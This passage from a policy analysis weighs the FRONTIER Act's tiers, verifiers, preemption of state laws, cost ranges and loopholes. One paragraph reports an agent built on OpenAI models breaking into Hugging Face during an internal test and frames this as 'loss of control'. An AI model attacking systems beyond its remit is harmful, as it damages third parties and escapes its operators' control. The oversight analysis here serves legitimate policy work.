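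| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every quarter |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

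The $5 billion figure covers revenue over 36 months, so a company that earns $1.7 billion a year could be in the top tier. Press accounts give the dollar figures correctly, but readers could easily mistake the $5 billion for annual revenue.

As in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still get a bad report from the verifier.

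An unfavorable report from the verifier has limited consequences. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't require it to carry them out. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional suspension order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier approach, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies fix problems. Trahan's outline would allow this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

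### The baseline

Without the bill, the California, New York and Illinois laws would still apply, and Illinois would require yearly audits from 2028. Six companies have also promised under the White House accord to hire outside auditors. These companies would therefore do most of what the bill requires anyway. The bill's main additions are the licensed verifier, federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the emergency orders.

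This baseline could change, because a presidential order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If courts struck down the three state laws, the bill would add more to companies' costs and more to safety.

The bill would also remove part of the baseline. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, but the word "new" is ambiguous, and California could argue that a law already in force isn't new.

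If the ban does cover existing laws, the dates leave a gap. The ban has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the duty to follow a safety framework starts a year later. If the President signed the bill on 1 July 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement, and nobody could enforce a federal one until July 2028. To close the gap, each part of the ban should start on the same day as the matching federal duty.

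The ban on state incident-reporting laws is also wider than the federal reporting duty, because it covers incidents involving "an AI model" while the duty covers only frontier models. A state could therefore lose the power to make a smaller developer report a dangerous failure that no federal law requires it to report. A court might read the ban more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but legislators shouldn't rely on that.

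### A low and a high cost estimate

The bill has no official list of the companies it would cover. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, refers to a "handful" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, estimates that the top tier would include about five companies. The most likely five are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have more than enough revenue, so whether they fall in the top tier depends on their AI development spending and on whether they have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Five to eight companies is a reasonable range for the top tier, but the numbers for the lower tiers are little better than guesses.

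The estimate below uses the Standard Cost Model plus fees. Every company count, hour and price in it is the author's assumption, chosen to show which figures matter. The low case assumes that state laws remain the baseline, so it counts only work beyond what those laws require. The high case assumes that courts strike those laws down and that companies would do nothing without the proposed law. This last assumption is deliberately extreme, since several companies published safety frameworks before any law required them.

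| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and incidents, for every frontier developer | 11 companies × 200 hours × $150 = $0.3 million | 24 companies × 3,000 hours × $300 = $21.6 million |
| Framework, audit and registration, for the upper two tiers | 8 companies × $200,000 = $1.6 million | 14 companies × $5 million = $70 million |
| Licensed verifier, for the top tier | 5 companies × $5 million = $25 million | 8 companies × $40 million = $320 million |
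| Total | $27 million | $412 million |

The high total is 15 times the low one. The cost of the verifier makes up 93% of the low total and 78% of the high one, so finding out what verification costs would improve the estimate far more than refining the estimate of paperwork hours.

A company in the top tier would pay between $5 million and $46 million a year. Since it spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, that is 0.2% to 1.4% of its spending. A company that only just qualifies as large spends $333 million a year and would pay at most about $6 million, or 1.8% of its spending. Neither cost is likely to keep a company out of the market.

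Emergency orders need a separate calculation. If a model earned $1 billion a month, a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost its developer $1.5 billion in sales. At a 1% chance each year, the expected annual loss would be $15 million, three times the low price assumed for a verifier. This figure excludes justified suspensions because the law intends their cost.

The bill would save companies money if it replaced three sets of reports with one, but probably not much, because the state laws resemble each other. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate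 covers state AI laws in general, most of which the FRONTIER Act would leave alone, so it is almost no help in assessing this bill.

### Who gains and who supports it

Developers that operate nationally gain from a single rule. Anthropic and OpenAI also gain from already knowing its content, because both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast, expects the industry to resist a federal bill less when it is modelled on laws that the companies helped shape. OpenAI's lobbyists are backing some of the bill's provisions, according to a Washington Examiner report relayed by amuse on X, a partisan newsletter.

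Audits benefit audit firms and developers that already pay for them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, sees support for outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft from June.

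Organisations that win licences gain most directly from the verifier requirement. Besides Fathom, its supporters include the auditing research institute AVERI, whose policy director praised the "strong auditing provisions" in a release archived by Capitol Releases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. In these markets, the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

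Emergency orders mainly benefit the public, but they also benefit developers. The bill makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders and means they need to persuade only one official, the Secretary of Commerce.

None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, but comparing the drafts gives investigators better leads. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years. The July bill covers fewer subjects, which favours the states, but has no expiry date, which favours developers. The public record should show who asked for each change.

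The rule for updating thresholds is also worth investigating. The bill directs the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms. Such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, yet the Under Secretary may only raise it. This restriction may be a drafting compromise or an attempt to reassure small companies, but it doesn't follow from the reason the bill gives.

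### Lawful ways round the definitions

Yew and colleagues' three conditions for avoision (lawful, against the intent and cheaper than complying) pick out several weak points in the text.

The definition of "affiliate" is probably a mistake. The revenue and spending thresholds count a developer together with its affiliates, but the definition covers only companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Most legal definitions say "directly or indirectly". Suppose a technology company with $300 billion in revenue directly owns a laboratory that earned $3 billion and spent $12 billion in 36 months. Under a literal reading, the parent isn't an affiliate, so the laboratory falls below the $5 billion revenue threshold and needs no licensed verifier. That would save $5 million to $40 million a year, and the only cost would be some legal advice. A court might reject this reading, but adding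 "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

A company can also move costs from one category to another. The definition of "AI-related development expenditures" includes training and evaluation but doesn't mention the cost of running a model for customers, and developers use the same chips for both. A developer that spends $6 billion on research staff and $8 billion on chips would have a total of $10.8 billion if it attributed 60% of the chip spending to development, but $9.6 billion, below the top tier, if it attributed 45%. Both shares might be defensible, so the Under Secretary would need an accounting rule based on recorded chip use.

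The June draft based its thresholds only on revenue, so a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales had no obligations. *Congress moves at tech pace* called this the "Ilya loophole" and says that the July bill fixes it, but the fix is only partial. A laboratory that has spent $8 billion and sold nothing must report incidents, and it must publish a report if it releases a model. It does not need a safety framework, an audit or quarterly reports on internal risks, because both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory might well stay in this position without trying to avoid the law. Basing the large tier on spending alone would close the gap.

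Distillation is another way to stay below the compute threshold. The bill counts the compute used for a model's original training and later fine-tuning but doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data with a larger model. The safety framework has to cover only "frontier models", so even the largest developer could leave a capable distilled model out of it.

The definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That makes sense for a dozen safety testers, but a company could stretch it to cover a six-month "evaluation" with 50,000 business customers and publish no report until the end. A limit on the number of users would prevent this with little added burden.

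The most important weakness may be the verifier's standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and expected damage from catastrophes of $20 billion would pass, even if a $1 billion safeguard would cut that damage in half. A developer can also make its model more likely to pass by predicting larger benefits, which nobody can check in advance. The verifier should therefore also ask whether the developer has left out any safeguard that would reduce expected damage by more than it costs.

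The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident also needs work. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a rival bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that outsiders can't use. The FRONTIER Act is better here because it covers "loss of control" without either exclusion. But it doesn't define the term, so a developer might claim that a model prompted to attack computers was under control when it attacked the wrong ones.

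### Whether enough verifiers exist

Nobody can count the qualified verifiers yet because the licensing rules don't exist, but demand is easier to estimate. If continuous assessment takes one full-time team per company, the top tier needs five to eight teams. The yearly audits would cover eight to 14 companies and need another three to five teams, if each team can do three audits a year. The total is eight to 13 teams, all staffed by people who understand frontier models.

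To avoid a shortage of verifiers, the bill delays the verifier requirement until a year after the first licence goes to an organisation with room for a client. But one verifier with room for one client would start that year for every company in the top tier. When it ended, companies without a verifier would risk fines of up to $1 million a day, and the verifier could charge almost any price. The requirement should start only when licensed verifiers can together serve all the companies that need one.

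A shortage of verifiers would also protect bad ones. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, for instance, a verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. But if two verifiers shared eight developers equally, revoking one licence would leave four developers without a verifier, and an official might hesitate to do it. The threat of revocation matters a great deal because the bill protects verifiers from all lawsuits over a catastrophe except those for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

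The Foundation for American Innovation expects the new market to attract former engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from government safety institutes. The licensing rules could exclude some of these people, since the bill requires independence from the AI industry and former engineers may still own shares in the companies they left. Requiring applicants to sell such shares would be better than excluding them.

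amuse on X warns that a scarcity of assessors could ration the right to compete, and gives the example of a laboratory with 12 engineers. That example doesn't fit, as the newsletter half concedes, because only the top tier needs a licensed verifier. Its practical suggestions are better. Verifiers should publish their waiting times, and a developer that changes verifier should be able to take its evidence along instead of repeating a year's work. The bill also has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on the market every year. The first report is due within a year of the law's adoption, possibly too late to prevent a shortage.

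### Direct government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough. Press accounts of his proposal give no thresholds. A Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal is more specific. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

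None of the three state laws requires approval or government testing before release, so the baseline for this proposal is lower and nearly all of its cost would be new. A compute threshold with no revenue or spending test might also impose the full requirements on small laboratories, which the FRONTIER Act mostly spares.

Delay would probably cost more than the tests. Suppose five developers each release two major models a year, and each month a release is delayed costs $100 million in profit. A one-month review of every release would cost them $1 billion a year in total, more than twice the high estimate for the FRONTIER Act. If officials tested the models while the developers were doing their own final checks, the delay could be close to zero. The burden therefore depends on how quickly the reviewing agency could work, and it doesn't yet have the staff.

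Government reviewers have a clear advantage in resisting capture, since they don't need to please a client to be hired again. But a single office that can block a release is an obvious target for lobbying, and a president could pressure it to favour one company or punish another. Established developers would gain if their existing models stayed on sale while a rival's new model was under review.

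Testing before release also wouldn't have covered the model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was using it only internally, but the FRONTIER Act's verifiers must look at internal use. A developer could also tune a model to a government test as easily as to a private one.

Government review doesn't solve the staffing problem, because the agency would compete for the same specialists while paying lower salaries. Combining the two proposals looks better than using either alone. Private verifiers could do the continuous work, and a small government team could repeat a random sample of their tests, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but it doesn't require random checks.

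### Trade-offs among burden, capture and gaming

Many of the possible repairs to the bill help with one problem and make another worse:

| Change | In the July bill? | Burden | Capture | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Officials may raise thresholds but not lower them | Falls for companies that drop out | Each review invites lobbying for another increase | Rises, since more capable models fit below it |
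| Phase-in | Most new duties start after a year | Falls, because companies can prepare | Gives companies time to seek weaker rules | Gives them time to restructure or release early |
| Random assignment of verifiers | No, developers choose | Rises when a new verifier has to learn a company's systems | Falls, because leniency doesn't win clients | Falls |
| Secret tests | No | Rises, because evaluators must keep replacing questions | Could rise, since outsiders can't check the tests | Falls until the questions leak |
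| Regulator's discretion | Some, over safety frameworks and extra assessments | Harder to predict | Rises, because lobbyists have one official to persuade | Falls |
| Expiry date | No | Falls if a useless duty ends, but planning is harder | Ends a captured rule, but also reopens a good one to lobbying | Companies may put off changes and wait |

The conflict is clearest in the exemptions. The bill's revenue tests protect small companies but also create the loophole for laboratories that sell nothing. Lowering the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cover more distilled models. If that brought in 20 more companies, each with the reporting costs assumed above, total reporting costs would rise by $0.6 million to $18 million a year, and most of the extra models might be harmless.

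Letting the Under Secretary designate individual models would be cheaper, because the official could add one dangerous distilled model and leave the other 19 companies alone. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and a well-connected company could ask them to designate a rival's model or leave out its own. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit favouritism but slow decisions.

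The bill bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but a developer can still refuse to hire the same auditor again. Random assignment would do little because there are only two verifiers for five developers, and a conflict of interest with one would leave only the other. The government could instead rotate verifiers every three years and pay them from a fund that all top-tier developers finance.

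Trahan's outline would instead override only the state laws that protect the public less than the bill does. Companies might then face several sets of rules, which would add to their compliance burden, but a weak federal standard could no longer replace a strong state one. Someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective", and companies would litigate over it. A simpler compromise would be to put an expiry date only on the ban on state laws. If Congress did nothing after three years, the states would regain their powers and the federal duties would continue, so developers that wanted a single rule would have a reason to help keep the federal one strong.

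### Deciding what to adopt

The cost range and the gaming review lead to a usable rule for each provision:

- Adopt it if its expected benefits exceed the high cost estimate even when 30% of the companies it is meant to cover escape.
- Amend it if it fails only because of a loophole or a needless cost that a change in wording would remove.
- Pilot it if the answer depends on a fact that a trial could establish.
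- Drop it if its benefits fall short of the low cost estimate even with full compliance.

The licensed verifier is suited to a pilot because it is unclear whether its benefits would exceed its costs. Suppose verification would reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Its expected benefit would be $100 million a year, which falls between the low cost estimate of $25 million and the high estimate of $320 million. The disaster's size and the reduction in risk are also assumptions, and the reduction is harder to check. A pilot could at least establish the price and show whether verifiers find faults.

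In a one-year trial, two verifiers could separately assess each top-tier developer and report to the Under Secretary, with no fines for what they find. The organisers would plant 20 known weaknesses in test systems. If each verifier found at least 15 and the price stayed near the low estimate, the requirement would be worth making permanent. If they found only five, more verification of the same kind would mostly add paperwork.

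| Provision | Decision on present evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and incidents | Adopt, after defining loss of control | Evidence that developers leave out serious incidents, which would call for inspections |
| Yearly audit | Amend, so that the developer doesn't choose the auditor | Illinois audits that find nothing while other checks find faults |
| Licensed verifier | Pilot | The price, and the share of planted faults found |
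| Emergency orders | Adopt, with an added power to order earlier repairs | Repeated orders that turn out to be mistaken |
| Thresholds | Amend, so that they can fall as well as rise | A better measure of dangerous abilities than compute |
| Ban on state laws | Amend, by matching its scope and dates to the federal duties | Evidence that differences between state laws are expensive |
| List of a private developer's former owners | Drop, unless officials can explain how they would use it | A case in which past ownership revealed a risk |

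The last row refers to a registration rule that would require a privately held developer to name everyone who had owned at least 5% of it in the previous five years. The cost is low, but the connection to catastrophic risk is unclear.

Waiting for better evidence could also be expensive. If a disaster would cause $50 billion in damage, the bill would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by about 0.05 percentage points at the low cost estimate, or 0.8 points at the high estimate. If the true reduction were 0.5 points, each year of delay would add $250 million in expected damage and save companies between $27 million and $412 million. Having no federal law would be less dangerous while the state laws survive, but those laws don't assign anyone to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as the bill's verifiers would. Congress could adopt the reporting duties, the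 cheapest provision, immediately and pilot the verifiers, the most expensive one, so that uncertainty about the verifiers doesn't delay the reporting.

Some data will be useful only if collection starts before the duties do. Developers should record what they spend on safety tests, audits and reports now, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline reliably two years later. Once the law applies, the Under Secretary should collect:

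- the hours and fees each duty takes, separately for the first year and later years
- the training compute of every model above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with chip records for a random sample
- each verifier's price, waiting time and clients
- every recommendation a verifier makes, and whether the developer carried it out
- changes between the draft and final versions of a verifier's report, and who asked for them
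- how each incident came to light, whether through the developer, a customer or an outsider
- officials' meetings with companies about thresholds, licences and minimum requirements

The bill already requires verifiers to describe any limits on their access and developers to explain what they remove from published reports. It doesn't require anyone to submit compliance costs or drafts of verifiers' reports. The most valuable information would be a record of which recommendations developers carried out. If they carried out nearly all of them, Congress wouldn't need to create a power to enforce them. Many ignored recommendations would be a strong reason to create that power before an emergency.
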